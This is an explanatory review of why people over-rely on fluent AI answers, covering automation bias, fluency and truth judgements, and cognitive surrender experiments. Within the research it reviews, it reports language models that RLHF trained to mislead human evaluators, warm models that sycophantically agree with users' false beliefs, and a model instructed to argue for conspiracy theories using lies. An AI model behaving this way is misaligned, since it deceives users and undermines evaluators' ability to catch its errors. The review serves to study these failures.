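# Over-reliance on fluent AI answers and why users miss the errors in them

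## What over-reliance is and how experiments measure it

People sometimes accept wrong answers from chatbots and AI search tools. Suppose a traveller asks a chatbot how long her passport must stay valid for a trip abroad. The chatbot replies clearly that three months beyond her return date is enough, but the country requires six. Her passport has four months left, so she doesn't check further, and the airline turns her away at check-in.

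Researchers call this over-reliance, which means accepting an AI answer that is wrong. Under-reliance is the opposite mistake, rejecting an AI answer that is right. The traveller would have made it if the chatbot had correctly told her that four months was enough and she had paid for a new passport anyway. Both terms describe what people do, whatever they feel about the machine. *Measuring and Mitigating Overreliance to Build Human-Compatible AI* (Ibrahim, Collins and colleagues, 2025) distinguishes over-reliance from trust because people also rely on a system to save time or effort. It traces the two mistakes to a 1997 typology by Parasuraman and Riley, who wrote of the "misuse" and "disuse" of automation.

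Alberdi and colleagues (2009) objected that the term "over-reliance" hints at a cause, and so leads people to choose remedies, such as training, that don't address other causes. The term is harmless as a name for the behaviour alone, but the objection is fair because counting the errors users accept doesn't explain why they accept them.

### Why a false answer reads as well as a true one

A language model, the kind of program behind a chatbot, learns which strings of words are likely by training on a very large body of text. Spelling and grammar follow patterns that recur throughout that text, so models rarely get them wrong. A particular person's birthday follows no such pattern, but a model that has not learned it can still produce a date in the right form and in a well-written sentence. A plausible statement that is false or unsupported is usually called a hallucination.

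Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025), in *Why Language Models Hallucinate*, describe asking DeepSeek-V3 in May 2025 for Kalai's birthday and telling it to answer only if it knew. In three attempts it gave three different dates, all wrong. They also proved that for facts that follow no pattern, such as birthdays, the hallucination rate after the first stage of training should be roughly at least the share of those facts that appear exactly once in the training text. If a fifth of birthdays appear once, the model should get at least about a fifth of birthdays wrong.

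Later training could teach a model to admit ignorance, but most of the tests developers use give one point for a right answer and none for "I don't know". A model with a one-in-ten chance of being right gains a tenth of a point on average by guessing and nothing by abstaining. Hallucination probably can't be eliminated entirely. *The System Hallucination Scale (SHS)* (2026) recounts a 2024 proof by Xu and colleagues that no language model can be free of hallucination on every possible input, alongside evidence that models carry usable internal signals of their own uncertainty. So for readers, an answer's fluency, meaning how easily it reads, is a poor guide to whether it is true.

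AI search adds a further difficulty because it can hide disagreement between sources. A link-based search engine would have given the traveller a list of pages, perhaps including the embassy's and an old travel blog with an outdated rule. She would have had to open them, and she might have noticed that they disagreed. An AI search tool reads such pages for her and writes one summary, with or without links, which saves her the work of comparing them. Experimenters can compare the two tools directly, for instance by having some people shop for an SUV with a link-based search engine and others with AI search.

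### Automation bias in cockpits and clinics

Research on the problem is older than chatbots and began with pilots. As flight computers took over navigation and fault detection, psychologists found crews making new kinds of mistakes. *Automation Bias*, a study by Mosier, Skitka and colleagues of pilots in highly computerised cockpits, used that term for errors people make when they rely on a machine's cues instead of searching for information themselves. A commission error is following a wrong prompt, and an omission error is missing a problem because the machine gave no prompt. In one study, every pilot who received a false automated alert to shut down an engine made a commission error by doing so, although the same pilots insisted in interviews that they would only have reduced the power to idle.

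Skitka described a cleaner measurement in *Automation*, a late-1990s report to NASA. In the experiment, 80 undergraduates flew a basic simulator, tracking a target while they watched gauges and a map. Half had an automated aid that announced events and told them which button to press. These students knew that the aid could fail but the gauges and map could not. The aid failed to announce six of the 100 events and gave a wrong instruction on another six.

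On average, students with the aid missed 2.44 of the six unannounced events, compared with 0.18 for students without it. The aided students also followed 3.92 of the six wrong instructions. They still did better overall, responding correctly to about 89 of the 100 events, against 84 for the unaided group. An aid can do real harm on the cases it gets wrong and still be worth having, which is easy to overlook in experiments that measure only the errors.

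Medical studies have found effects in the same direction as the cockpit results. *Augmentation or erosion?* (Sánchez, 2026) reviews an eye-tracking study in which ten British breast-screening readers examined 60 cases with and without AI prompts. On the cases that the AI missed, the readers' median sensitivity (the share of cancers found) was 71% without the prompts and 39% with them. The size of the drop is uncertain because the study was small and deliberately included a large number of AI errors.

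People can make both mistakes with chatbots. The traveller made the first when she followed a false statement. She might have made the second if the chatbot had stated the passport rule correctly but left out that she also needed a visa. Chatbot experiments have mostly measured the first mistake, probably because it is easier to measure, since participants can't reject a sentence that is missing.

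### What each kind of experiment can show

To measure how often people accept wrong answers, experimenters have to show them some. One way is to use planted errors, which are wrong answers that the experimenters arrange for participants to see. The experimenters then know exactly which answers are wrong, and every participant sees the same ones. However, planted errors may be more frequent or stranger than the errors a real system makes.

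In a mammography experiment by Dratsch and colleagues, for instance, 27 radiologists were given suggestions that they believed came from an AI, though no AI was used. The first ten suggestions were correct, to establish the system's credibility, and 12 of the next 40 were wrong. The radiologists' readings were much less accurate when the suggestion was wrong. Sánchez accepts this as proof that radiologists are open to bad advice, but not as an estimate of how often it misleads them in routine screening, where systems err far less than 30% of the time. Experiments like this could understate or overstate how often people are misled. People who catch several errors may grow wary, while a carefully written false answer may fool more of them than a model's own mistakes would.

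Natural errors, which a real model makes unprompted, avoid this problem but create others. A model that is wrong only 5% of the time produces few errors to study, so the experiment needs many more participants or questions. The model is also likely to fail on hard questions, which people would often have got wrong without it. The results also go out of date, because next year's model makes different mistakes. Raees and Papangelis (2026), in *From Trust to Appropriate Reliance*, reviewed 22 experiments on whether people rely on AI appropriately and found that seven used a simulated AI. Twenty of the 22 recruited lay people or crowd workers, often for tasks in which they had no expertise and nothing at stake.

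Experiments also differ in who asks the questions. If all participants read the same transcript of someone else's conversation, the experimenter can change one feature, such as the tone, and attribute any difference in the results to it. But these participants don't need the answer and can't ask follow-up questions. People who type their own questions behave more naturally, but each sees different text, some of it free of errors. Ibrahim and colleagues argue that the traditional measures don't work well in these conversations, because a long exchange may have no single moment when the user accepts an answer. A user may accept one claim in an answer and discard another, or adopt the chatbot's framing of the problem but reject its advice. They propose tracking reliance turn by turn and recording whether people click on sources.

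Experiments also differ in what they ask participants to do with an answer. Some ask them to rate how credible or trustworthy it seems, while others have them choose, diagnose or buy. Ratings are easy to collect but can differ from behaviour. The students in Skitka's study estimated the aid's reliability at about 82%, below the true figure of 94%, yet they followed most of its wrong instructions. From the questionnaire alone, they would have seemed sceptical. Raees and Papangelis also conclude from their review that high trust ratings do not show that people rely on a system when they should.

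Results can also depend on whether participants answer before they see the AI's answer. In 20 of the experiments in that review, participants answered first, saw the AI's answer, and could then revise their own. This shows who changed their mind and in which direction, but it differs from ordinary use, where people often consult a chatbot because they have no answer yet. Someone who has just committed to an answer may defend it. Berger, Analytis and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond AI advice*, found that people often did this in ten datasets on tasks such as diagnosing skin cancer and spotting deepfakes. These involved AI classifiers, which output a label or a probability, rather than chatbots. When the AI contradicted them, people adopted its answer only 34% of the time if it was right, and kept their own correct answer 80% of the time if it was wrong. Experiments that ask for an answer first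 may therefore understate how readily people accept a wrong answer to a question they have not yet thought about.

Finally, experimenters must decide whether to let participants consult other sources. In a closed experiment, participants have only the answer and what they already know, so the experiment measures whether they can recognise an error. If they can search the web freely, it measures whether they bother to check and whether checking helps, which is closer to daily life. The traveller could have found the embassy's page in a minute, but a closed experiment would not have let her look. A high miss rate in that kind of experiment is therefore weak evidence of how diligently people check.

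### Miss rate, false alarm rate and discrimination

When people accept or reject the AI answers they are shown, two rates describe the result. The miss rate is the share of wrong answers they accept, and the false alarm rate is the share of correct answers they reject. Both are needed because someone who rejects every answer has a miss rate of zero but gains nothing from the correct ones.

Counting how often people agree with the AI doesn't measure over-reliance either, because the count doesn't separate agreement with right answers from agreement with wrong ones. *An Empirical Evaluation of Predicted Outcomes as Explanations in Human-AI Decision-Making* (2022) illustrates this with an AI that is right two times out of three and people who follow it two times out of three.

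The same paper shows that the accuracy they reach together can range from 33.3% to 100%. For example, if the AI answers two of three questions correctly, people who follow its two right answers and overrule the wrong one get all three right. Others who follow the wrong answer and only one of the right ones get just one right, even though they agree with the AI equally often.

What separates these people is discrimination, or how well they tell wrong answers from right ones, as distinct from how suspicious they are of all answers. The standard measure comes from signal detection theory, a branch of psychology that studies how people pick a signal out of noise:

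d' = z(share of wrong answers rejected) − z(share of right answers rejected)

The function z converts a share into a position on the bell curve, so z(0.50) is 0, z(0.84) is about 1 and z(0.16) is about −1. A d' of 0 means people reject right answers as often as wrong ones. A higher d' means they are better at telling the two apart.

Suppose two groups each see 100 answers, 20 wrong and 80 right. Each group rejects 10 of the wrong answers. Group A also rejects 4 of the right answers, and group B rejects 32. Group B then sees a banner warning that the chatbot makes mistakes, followed by another 100 answers with the same mix.

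| Invented group | Wrong answers rejected (of 20) | Right answers rejected (of 80) | Miss rate | False alarm rate | d' |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 10 | 4 | 50% | 5% | 1.64 |
| B | 10 | 32 | 50% | 40% | 0.25 |
| B after the warning | 16 | 58 | 20% | 72.5% | 0.24 |

Groups A and B have the same miss rate, but A can tell good answers from bad and B barely can. The warning cuts B's miss rate from 50% to 20%, but B now also rejects most of the correct answers and is no better at telling them from the wrong ones. Reporting only the miss rate would make B's general suspicion look like an improvement in skill.

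Real experiments show such shifts. Benk and Miller (2026), in *Same Performance, Hidden Bias*, asked 290 people whether a given theme was present in sets of 16 words. Some of them saw recommendations that GPT-4 had generated in advance and that were right 70% of the time. The recommendations lowered people's criterion, the amount of evidence they wanted before saying that the theme was there. Neither accuracy nor d' differed significantly between the groups. (Their d' measures how well people detected themes, which is not quite the same as detecting AI errors.)

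The formula doesn't work at 0% or 100%, where z is infinite, and a person who sees three planted errors may easily catch all three. *Measuring the Human Contribution When AI Is Allowed* (2026), a proposal for testing how well people check AI-assisted work, gives the usual remedy, which is to add one half to the number caught and one to the number shown. Three out of three becomes 3.5 out of 4, or 87.5%. The estimate is still crude with so few errors per person, so the proposal also recommends pooling several items.

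### Why a group without AI is necessary

The traveller might already have believed that three months was enough, in which case the chatbot confirmed her mistake but did not cause it. To measure how much an AI adds to people's errors, an experimenter needs a comparison group, or a set of cases, without the AI.

In *Automation bias in electronic prescribing*, Lyell, Magrabi and colleagues (2017) had 120 senior medical students prescribe for nine invented patients. Every case contained one drug that was dangerous for that patient. Software alerts sometimes worked, sometimes failed and were sometimes absent, and the students could open a drug reference at any time. They missed the dangerous drug in 77.8% of cases when the alerts failed to flag it, 49.1% when they had no alerts, and 8.3% when the alerts worked. The faulty alerts therefore account for about 29 percentage points of the 77.8%, and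 the rest reflects what the students did not know or did not look up.

In the same experiment, students made commission errors by withholding a safe drug in 64.3% of cases when an alert wrongly warned against it, compared with 7.4% when they had no alerts. The software therefore caused nearly all of these errors. Missed dangers were more frequent, but commission errors rose further above the no-alert baseline.

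Some researchers include the baseline in their definition of over-reliance. Raees and Papangelis found that ten of their 22 studies counted anyone who ended up with the AI's wrong answer as over-reliant. Another ten used a stricter rule, counting only people who gave up a correct answer for the AI's wrong one. Only the broader rule counts someone who had already chosen the wrong answer before the AI agreed with it. The strict rule isolates the AI's influence better, but it requires people to answer before seeing the AI's answer, and it misses those who doubted their own wrong answer until the AI agreed with it.

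The choice of denominator also changes the figures. *AI, Take the Wheel* (2026), a study of teams answering questions with AI help, reports that the AI misled teams in 1.7% of all cases in which they began with the right answer. In the datasets that Berger and colleagues analysed, people gave up a correct answer about 20% of the time, but that rate counts only cases in which the AI wrongly contradicted them. Because the denominators differ, the two figures do not show a tenfold difference in gullibility.

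The miss rate follows the broad rule, which suits chatbot experiments because many of them never collect a first answer. It therefore needs to be compared with results from a group without AI. This comparison can also show how much the AI helps. Estimates from Berger and colleagues imply that people with AI advice were about 5.5 percentage points more accurate than people without it when the AI was right, and about 5.3 points less accurate when it was wrong. Since the AI was right in 77% of cases, the advice helped on balance.

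### Three explanations and their predictions

Researchers have three main explanations for why users miss these errors, and all three can be partly true. The first is that fluent, confident or friendly wording makes an answer seem more likely to be correct than it is. If so, people should catch more errors when the same false claim is worded more plainly or hesitantly.

Another view is that a ready-made answer replaces the judgment people would otherwise have formed. If so, changing the answer's tone should have little effect on how many errors people catch, and they should catch more when they have to commit to their own answer, or stop and think, before seeing the machine's.

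The third view is that accepting most answers unchecked is sensible because most are right and checking takes time, even if this leaves people complacent when a usually reliable system fails. If this view is right, people will catch more errors when errors become more common, when a mistake would have worse consequences for them, or when checking becomes easier.

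## First view: fluent, friendly wording makes wrong answers seem right

According to the first view, the traveller believed the chatbot's answer about her passport partly because it was clear and grammatical. This view builds on a finding psychologists made long before chatbots existed, that people are more inclined to believe a statement when it is easy to take in.

### Why easy reading feels like truth

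Faint print, tangled grammar and rare words make a sentence harder to read. Readers notice how easy a sentence is to read, but they seldom notice why. Familiar things are usually easy to process, so a sentence that reads easily can feel like something the reader already knew. Familiarity is a fair sign of truth, because people repeat the real capital of Peru far more often than any false one. But good prose can also make a sentence feel familiar, and then the feeling is a less reliable sign that the sentence is true.

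Reber and Schwarz (1999) showed in *Effects of Perceptual Fluency on Judgments of Truth* that the colour of the print alone can make a statement seem more likely to be true. They showed people statements such as "Osorno is in Chile" on a white background, some in colours that stood out and some in colours that were harder to read. The colour was unrelated to whether the statement was true. People judged the harder-to-read statements true about half the time, as they would by guessing, and the easier ones true more often.

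Repetition also makes statements more believable. In *Frequency and the Conference of Referential Validity* (1977), Hasher, Goldstein and Toppino found that people rated trivia statements as more likely to be true when they heard them again weeks later. Psychologists call this the truth effect. In *Knowledge Does Not Protect Against Illusory Truth* (2015), Fazio, Brashier and colleagues found that repetition made false statements more believable even to people who had shown elsewhere that they knew the right answer.

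People seem to learn from experience to associate ease of reading with truth, and they can unlearn it. In *Reversing the Truth Effect*, Unkelbach (2007) gave people practice with statements that tended to be false when they were easy to read. Afterwards, they were less inclined to believe easy-to-read statements. Chatbot users get no such practice, because right and wrong answers read equally well and users often don't find out which were wrong.

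Trusting good writing is a sensible habit on the web, but it could mislead people who use chatbots. Suppose that 90% of well-written web pages about visa rules are right, but only 60% of badly written ones, because people who write carefully also tend to check their facts. If a reader applies the same habit to a chatbot that always writes well but is right 75% of the time, she will treat its answers as though 90% of them were right. The good writing will make her less suspicious of every answer, and it won't help her tell which ones are wrong.

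Vidotto's essay *Plausibility, Persuasion, and Truth* (2026) lists the truth effect among the weaknesses that make people vulnerable to false but fluent AI text. This reasonably extends the older work, but those experiments mostly used single sentences of trivia. A chatbot's answer may run to several paragraphs, with reasons and examples, so the effect needs testing on such answers.

### Fluency, confidence and warmth

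Fluent wording can mislead readers, and so can a confident tone or a warm, friendly one. *Training language models to be warm can reduce accuracy and increase sycophancy* (Ibrahim, Hafner and Rocher, 2026) defines a language model's warmth as how far its answers make users think it means well.

The chatbot could have given the traveller the same wrong rule in several styles. "Three months after your return is enough" is fluent and fairly neutral. "Three months is definitely enough" is more confident but no easier to read. "How exciting that you're going! Three months is enough, so you can stop worrying" is warmer. A sentence requiring "validity of not less than three months subsequent to the date of return" is harder to read than the others, though some readers might find it more official.

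Each style would persuade in a different way. Fluency would make the rule feel familiar. Confidence works because people usually hedge when they don't know something, and others expect them to. Researchers can test this effect by adding "I'm not sure, but" to an otherwise identical answer. Warmth might lead the traveller to treat the chatbot as someone on her side, and people don't usually question a helpful friend closely.

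Experiments often change several of these features at once. A chatty answer tends to be warmer than an encyclopedia entry, and it also responds to the question the user asked. McVerry (2026), in *Chatty chatbots can mislead users, but verification tools help, researchers find*, reports that people trusted chatbots more when they were more conversational, even when the chatbots were wrong. Any of these differences could explain that result.

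### Experiments that changed the style and kept the errors

In 2026, communication scientists at Radboud University in the Netherlands studied how a chatbot's style and accuracy affect users' ratings of it. According to the university's *ChatGPT and other AI chatbots*, users rated an eloquent chatbot that gave wrong answers just as highly as a curt one that gave correct answers.

It is easy to read too much into that comparison, because the two chatbots differ in both style and accuracy. Two quite different sets of ratings would produce it:

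| Invented ratings out of 7 | Curt and right | Curt and wrong | Fluent and right | Fluent and wrong |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fluency earns an extra point | 5 | 4 | 6 | 5 |
| Fluency hides the errors | 5 | 3 | 5 | 5 |

In both rows, the fluent chatbot with wrong answers gets the same rating as the curt one with right answers. Readers in the top row take off a point for errors in either style, so they tell right answers from wrong ones equally well in both styles and rate fluent text higher overall. Readers in the bottom row take off points for errors only when the text is curt. The equal ratings show that style can make up for inaccuracy, but they don't show that readers failed to notice the mistakes.

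Earlier work gives some support to the bottom row, at least for conversational presentation. *Conversational presentation mode increases credibility judgements during information search with ChatGPT* (Anderl et al., 2024) reports two experiments in which people judged accurate or partly inaccurate information. Some saw it as static text in an online encyclopedia, while others followed what looked like someone's exchange with a text chatbot or a voice assistant. People were better at detecting inaccuracies in the encyclopedia version, although the information was the same. Social presence, the sense of dealing with another being, accounted for at least part of the difference.

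*Trusting health information from large language models, online articles, and discussion forums* describes a similar pattern for medical claims. Readers rated true texts as more credible than false ones in every format. On average, they rated texts laid out as a conversation with a language model about as credible as the same texts laid out as an online article. But they found the false texts more credible in the conversation format, which narrowed the gap between their ratings of true and false texts.

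In that study, texts laid out as a discussion forum got the highest ratings, and false claims also seemed to be rated higher in that format. Polish alone doesn't easily explain this, since the texts were the same in each format and few people associate forums with polished writing. In a forum, as with a chatbot, one party appears to be answering another. Conversation may therefore do more than ease of reading to make readers less wary.

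An older experiment also counts against a simple version of the view. In July 2023, for *Do You Trust ChatGPT?* (2023), Huschens, Briesch and colleagues showed 606 people short texts on four subjects, including Canada and the US Senate. Each person read the introductions to two Wikipedia articles and two texts of similar length by GPT-3.5. All four texts appeared in the same layout, which was ChatGPT's, Wikipedia's or plain text. The layout made little difference to how credible readers found the texts. They found GPT-3.5's texts clearer and more engaging than the human ones, but no more competent or trustworthy.

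If clarity alone produced belief, readers should have trusted the clearer texts more, but they did not. The effect might have been too small to detect among texts that all read reasonably well. The experiment is also less relevant to missed errors than its subject suggests, because the researchers checked GPT-3.5's texts and found no major mistakes. People were right to trust these accurate AI texts about as much as Wikipedia.

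The evidence on friendliness is mixed. In an online experiment, Bernhard, Brendel and Lichtenberg (*Can you imagine?*, 2025) found that hallucinations reduced customers' satisfaction less when the customers perceived the chatbot as more human. This doesn't show that they missed the errors, because customers can notice a mistake and forgive it.

Pak, Rovira and McLaughlin, in *Polite AI mitigates user susceptibility to AI hallucinations*, report the opposite effect. They gave separate groups a difficult quiz, varied the chatbot's etiquette, and found that politeness made people less susceptible to its hallucinations. A polite assistant can still be reserved, so the result may not apply to an effusively warm one. But it shows that a pleasant manner doesn't always make people more gullible.

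### Why chatbots write persuasively

A chatbot's style comes partly from how developers train it. After a model has learned to predict text, developers commonly ask people to compare several of its answers and say which are better. They train a second program, called a reward model, on these ratings to predict which answers people will prefer. Then they adjust the language model so that its answers score higher. This method, called reinforcement learning from human feedback, rewards whatever makes raters prefer an answer. If raters overlook an error because the answer sounds confident, training rewards the confident tone and doesn't penalize the error.

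Hosking, Blunsom and Bartolo (2023), in *Human Feedback Is Not Gold Standard*, tested whether assertive wording leads raters to miss errors. They had language models write more or less assertively and compared the errors crowd workers marked with those more careful annotators found. The crowd workers underestimated the rate of factual errors in assertive answers. The researchers also found preliminary evidence that training on human feedback makes models more assertive.

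*Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF* (Wen, Zhong and colleagues, 2024) measured how well people caught mistakes in answers from small language models, before and after the models were trained on human feedback. The evaluators had a few minutes to judge each answer. The training made the models better at convincing the evaluators but not better at the tasks. The share of wrong answers that the evaluators accepted as correct rose by about 24 percentage points on questions about long passages and by about 18 points on programming problems.

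This is strong evidence that training can make errors harder to catch, because it counts the wrong answers people accepted, whereas the Radboud comparison used ratings. It is weaker evidence that wording is the cause. After training, the models also offered invented or selective evidence and argued more consistently for wrong answers, and a reader who accepts an answer because of a fabricated quotation isn't being persuaded by its tone. Both experiments used models that are now old, and developers have since changed their methods.

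Researchers have raised the same concern about later models. Ibrahim, Hafner and Rocher cite later research in which training on human preferences made models seem more helpful but less accurate. They suspect that raters may implicitly reward warmth over correctness. Their own experiment, however, changed the models' tone without using ratings.

### Warmer models make more mistakes

Companies now train some chatbots to be friendly or empathetic, assuming that this doesn't affect their accuracy. Ibrahim, Hafner and Rocher at the University of Oxford tested this assumption on five models from 2024: GPT-4o, two sizes of Llama 3.1, Mistral Small and Qwen 2.5. They had GPT-4o rewrite ChatGPT's replies from 1,617 real conversations in a warmer style, with instructions to keep the meaning and the facts. Then they trained each model on the rewritten replies.

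The researchers asked each model factual and medical questions before and after this training. The original models got between 4% and 35% of the questions wrong, depending on the model and the test. The warm versions had higher error rates on all four tests, by 8.6 percentage points on medical exam questions, 8.4 on common misconceptions, 5.4 on conspiracy theories and 4.9 on trivia.

The gap grew when the question came with an expression of sadness or a mistaken belief:

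| What the user's message contained | Extra errors by warm models (percentage points) |
|---|---|
| The question alone | 7.4 |
| The question and an emotion | 8.9 |
| The question and sadness | 11.9 |
| The question and a wrong belief | 11 |
| The question, a wrong belief and an emotion | 12.1 |

Agreeing with a user's mistaken belief is called sycophancy. In one example, a user feels down and thinks the Earth is flat. The original model gently corrects the belief, while the warm one sympathizes and agrees. Synthetic Society's (2026) summary of the study gives a more dangerous example. When asked whether coughing can prevent a heart attack, most models call the idea a hoax, but a warmer model might call coughing "an interesting response" and describe it favorably.

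The researchers tested whether warmth itself caused the extra errors. Any extra training can damage a model, so they trained three of the models on the same conversations rewritten in a cold style, meaning direct, concise and emotionally neutral. The cold models' error rates ranged from 3 points higher than the originals' to 13 points lower. The warm models also scored about as well as before on tests of broad knowledge and school mathematics, except for the smallest model, which lost 8.6 points on the knowledge test. Warm answers were shorter on average, but adjusting for length reduced the gap in error rates only slightly, from 7.4 to 7.0 points.

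Instructing a model to be warm had a smaller and less consistent effect than training it to be warm. The study's abstract reports a rise in errors of 10 to 30 percentage points, but the average rise on plain questions was 7.4 points, which is a better guide to ordinary factual queries. Commercial training is also more elaborate than the researchers' method, and they say they don't know how large the effect is in products people use.

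The study shows that warm models may give users more errors to miss. It can't show that a friendly tone makes people more likely to miss an error, because no users judged whether the answers were true. If people also trust warm answers more, the two effects compound. Suppose making a model warmer raises its wrong answers from 10 in 100 to 17, and its users' miss rate from 50% to 60%. Users would then accept about ten wrong answers instead of five. An experiment that gave people the same errors in a cold and a warm style would detect only the change in miss rate, and would find that they accepted six wrong answers instead of five.

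### From credibility ratings to decisions

Much of the evidence that style affects readers comes from ratings, which are a weak guide to behaviour. The traveller might have found the chatbot's reply perfectly credible and still opened the embassy's website, because missing a flight is expensive. Proponents can reply that credibility matters earlier, when people decide whether to check at all. That is plausible, but testing it requires experiments that record whether people check and what they choose.

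Critics also object that many participants only read an exchange. Anderl and colleagues concede that their participants passively watched or listened to someone else's search, so the results might differ in real use. They argue that the effect of conversational presentation should, if anything, be stronger when people take part themselves, because a real exchange creates a greater sense of social presence. But the effect could also be weaker, because someone who cares about the answer may read it more critically, and a follow-up question can expose a contradiction.

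In *Countering climate misinformation with large language models* (Wang, 2026), American adults held their own conversations with ChatGPT to evaluate claims about the climate, then rated how credible its responses were. Participants' own characteristics mattered most, with higher ratings from younger people, people already familiar with ChatGPT and people who accepted the scientific consensus. After Wang allowed for these differences, responses with a more positive tone and richer content still tended to get higher ratings.

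This fits the first view, but it suggests that wording has a modest influence compared with what people bring to the conversation. It is also only a correlation. ChatGPT may have answered more positively when a user was friendly or already agreed with it, and answers with richer content may have deserved higher ratings. When other researchers varied a chatbot's warmth and let people check its claims, warmth affected reliance only indirectly, by making people agree more with the chatbot when it was wrong.

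The most serious rival to the first view is that chatbots persuade through what they claim, regardless of style. In *AI can effectively promote conspiracies unless it is truth constrained*, Costello, Pelrine and colleagues (2026) had 3,996 Americans talk with a language model about a conspiracy theory they were unsure about. The researchers told the model to argue either for or against the theory, and allowed it to lie. It moved people's beliefs substantially in both directions, with no consistent advantage for the truth. The researchers cite earlier findings that language models persuade by supplying a lot of relevant evidence.

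One of their results supports that explanation. When they told the model to use only accurate information, it became far less effective at promoting conspiracies. That instruction limited what the model could claim, but there is no obvious reason it would have made the prose less fluent. If fluency were enough, the model should have remained persuasive.

Proponents of the first view can also point out that people who had talked to the model that promoted conspiracies rated it as more informative and more collaborative than people rated the model that debunked them, and they came away with more trust in AI. Their impression of quality was therefore a poor guide to truth. Fluency might also allow a long false argument to work, since readers who struggle with the sentences may give up before they reach the evidence. But the model wrote fluently whichever side it took, so these experiments can't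 show how much the prose contributed. Researchers would have to give people the same false evidence in good and bad prose and see which version they act on.

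## Second view: a ready-made answer takes the place of the user's own judgment

According to the second view, the traveller went wrong because the chatbot gave her a finished answer, and its wording mattered little. Once she had it, she had no reason to work one out herself or look for another.

This would explain why people also follow automated alerts that aren't eloquent, such as the one that led pilots to shut down an engine and the prescribing alerts that led medical students to withhold safe drugs. If people make the same mistake without fluent or friendly wording, such wording can't be necessary for over-reliance, though it may still make the mistake more common.

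### What readers lose when one answer replaces a list

The argument is older than ChatGPT, because search engines had already begun to answer questions themselves. *The dilemma of the direct answer* (Potthast, Hagen and Stein, 2021) described how search engines first compiled sources, then recommended a single source, and then extracted an answer from it. Users seem to prefer direct answers, but the paper argued that the drawbacks are greater than they first appear. In *Generative Search and Biases*, Potthast (2023) asked how far users give up accuracy for speed, and what fraction of the possible answers they still consider. The traveller considered only the chatbot's answer of three months, whereas a page of links might have led her to consider six as well.

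A list gives readers several clues they can use without knowing the subject. They can often tell from the web address whether an embassy or a travel agent published a page, and from the date whether it might be outdated. The most useful clue is probably disagreement between pages, because even a reader who knows nothing about passports can see from it that something is wrong.

A list also works better for a vague question. Search queries are often short and can mean several things, so search engines commonly include pages that fit different meanings, as Zamani of Microsoft explained in *Conversational Search* (2020), a report on a seminar of search researchers. A spoken reply has no room for several meanings. Passport rules can depend on nationality, for example, so a list might include pages for citizens of several countries, while a single answer has to be based on one assumed nationality.

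Shah and Bender (2022), in *Situating Search*, used similar points to criticize plans from Google for language models that would answer questions as an expert does. One of their examples is an American who searches for the number of a 24-hour advice nurse, unaware that the right number depends on her hospital or insurance plan. A page of links would show several providers' names, so she might realize that the choice matters. The example draws on Bender's own experience. The University of Washington's *Preserving context and user intent in the future of web search* (2022) recounts a long wait on hold for a nurse who couldn't help because Bender's friend had the wrong medical plan.

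Shah and Bender also argued that an answer seems more final than a list of places to look. In 2021, Google answered the question "What is the ugliest language in India?" with Kannada, which about 40 million people speak. A person might have replied that no language is the ugliest, but by answering the question, Google seemed to accept its premise. The answer was a plain snippet on a search page, so warmth or a conversational manner can't explain why it seemed authoritative.

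They add that a chatbot can seem objective because it is not a person, and well informed because it seems to draw on all the world's knowledge. Readers can at least ask who wrote a set of search results and what is missing from them, but they have little basis for asking this about a single answer assembled from many sources.

*Situating Search* makes an argument and reports no experiment. It acknowledges that lists of search results have faults too, since publishers of misinformation can get their pages ranked beside credible ones. It also accepts that a direct answer can serve people well when they know exactly what they are looking for. Part of its criticism is now out of date, because many AI search tools add links and chatbots can ask what the user means. But links restore the lost clues only for people who open them.

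Many users want to avoid that work. *Evaluating Generative Ad Hoc Information Retrieval* (2023) describes a generated answer as sparing them from collecting information from the "ten blue links" of a traditional results page. *Delphic Costs and Benefits in Web Search* (2023) also describes chatbots as saving effort, but notes that the time saved is lost if people have to check every answer.

A direct answer may change what people look at even when the links are still there. *Providing Direct Answers in Search Results* (Wu, Sanderson and colleagues, 2020) tracked people's eyes as they read results pages. When a page included a direct answer, people concentrated more on the top items. This fits the second view, but it shows only where people looked. If the answer was right, they may have had good reason to stop reading.

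### The theory of cognitive surrender

In *Thinking—Fast, Slow, and Artificial* (2026), Shaw and Nave developed the second view into a psychological theory and tested it in three experiments. Psychologists often divide thinking into System 1, which is fast and intuitive, and System 2, which is slow and deliberate. Shaw and Nave add a System 3, which is reasoning that a machine does outside the person's head.

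In the older theory, people start to deliberate when they notice a conflict or doubt their first hunch. Shaw and Nave argue that a ready answer from AI can remove that conflict or doubt by making the matter feel settled, so deliberation never begins. They call the result cognitive surrender: adopting an AI's answer as one's own judgment with little or no scrutiny.

They distinguish surrender from cognitive offloading, in which a person hands over part of a task but keeps thinking. Someone who adds up a restaurant bill on a calculator and notices an absurd total is offloading. They also see surrender as broader than automation bias, because it is a general dependence on the machine's judgment.

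### Reasoning problems with an unreliable chatbot

To test the theory, Shaw and Nave needed questions that people could answer correctly if they stopped to think. They adapted seven from the Cognitive Reflection Test, whose problems each have a tempting wrong answer. In the best-known problem, a bat and a ball cost $1.10 together, the bat costs a dollar more than the ball, and people have to work out the price of the ball. Many people say 10 cents, but the correct answer is five cents, because if the ball cost 10 cents, the bat alone would cost $1.10.

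Participants typed their own answers and, on most questions, could choose to consult ChatGPT, running GPT-4o, in a window on the same page. For each question, hidden instructions made the chatbot give either the correct answer or the tempting wrong one, chosen at random, with a short explanation. Participants did not know that it was wrong about half the time. The three experiments and a small online repeat of the first collected 9,593 answers from 1,372 people.

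The first experiment had 359 participants in a laboratory, 121 of them without a chatbot. The others could use one, and opened it on slightly more than half of the questions. When they did, they followed 92.7% of its right answers and 79.8% of its wrong ones. People without a chatbot answered 45.8% of the questions correctly. Those with one answered 71.0% correctly when it was set to be right and 31.5% when it was set to be wrong, counting questions on which they never opened it.

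The first two percentages are enough to work out discrimination. Participants rejected 20.2% of wrong answers and 7.3% of right ones:

d' = z(0.202) − z(0.073) = −0.83 − (−1.45) = 0.62

Participants could tell right answers from wrong ones a little, but they accepted nearly everything, so they missed about 80% of the wrong answers. A more cautious group with the same ability to tell them apart (d') could have rejected 62% of the wrong answers, but it would also have rejected 38% of the right ones.

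The chatbot also made people more confident. Those who had it rated their confidence at 77.0% on average, compared with 65.3% for those without it. Their confidence didn't fall significantly when they happened to get more of the wrong answers. The theory would predict this, since people who feel that a question is settled have little reason to doubt their answer.

### Time pressure, rewards and feedback

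If people accept wrong answers because they don't deliberate, giving them less time should make them do so more often. In the second experiment, 485 people could use the chatbot on every question except one, which served as a baseline. Some had 30 seconds per question and the rest had no limit. The time limit hurt people's own reasoning. On the question without the chatbot, 32.6% of those with the limit answered correctly, compared with 46.9% of those without it.

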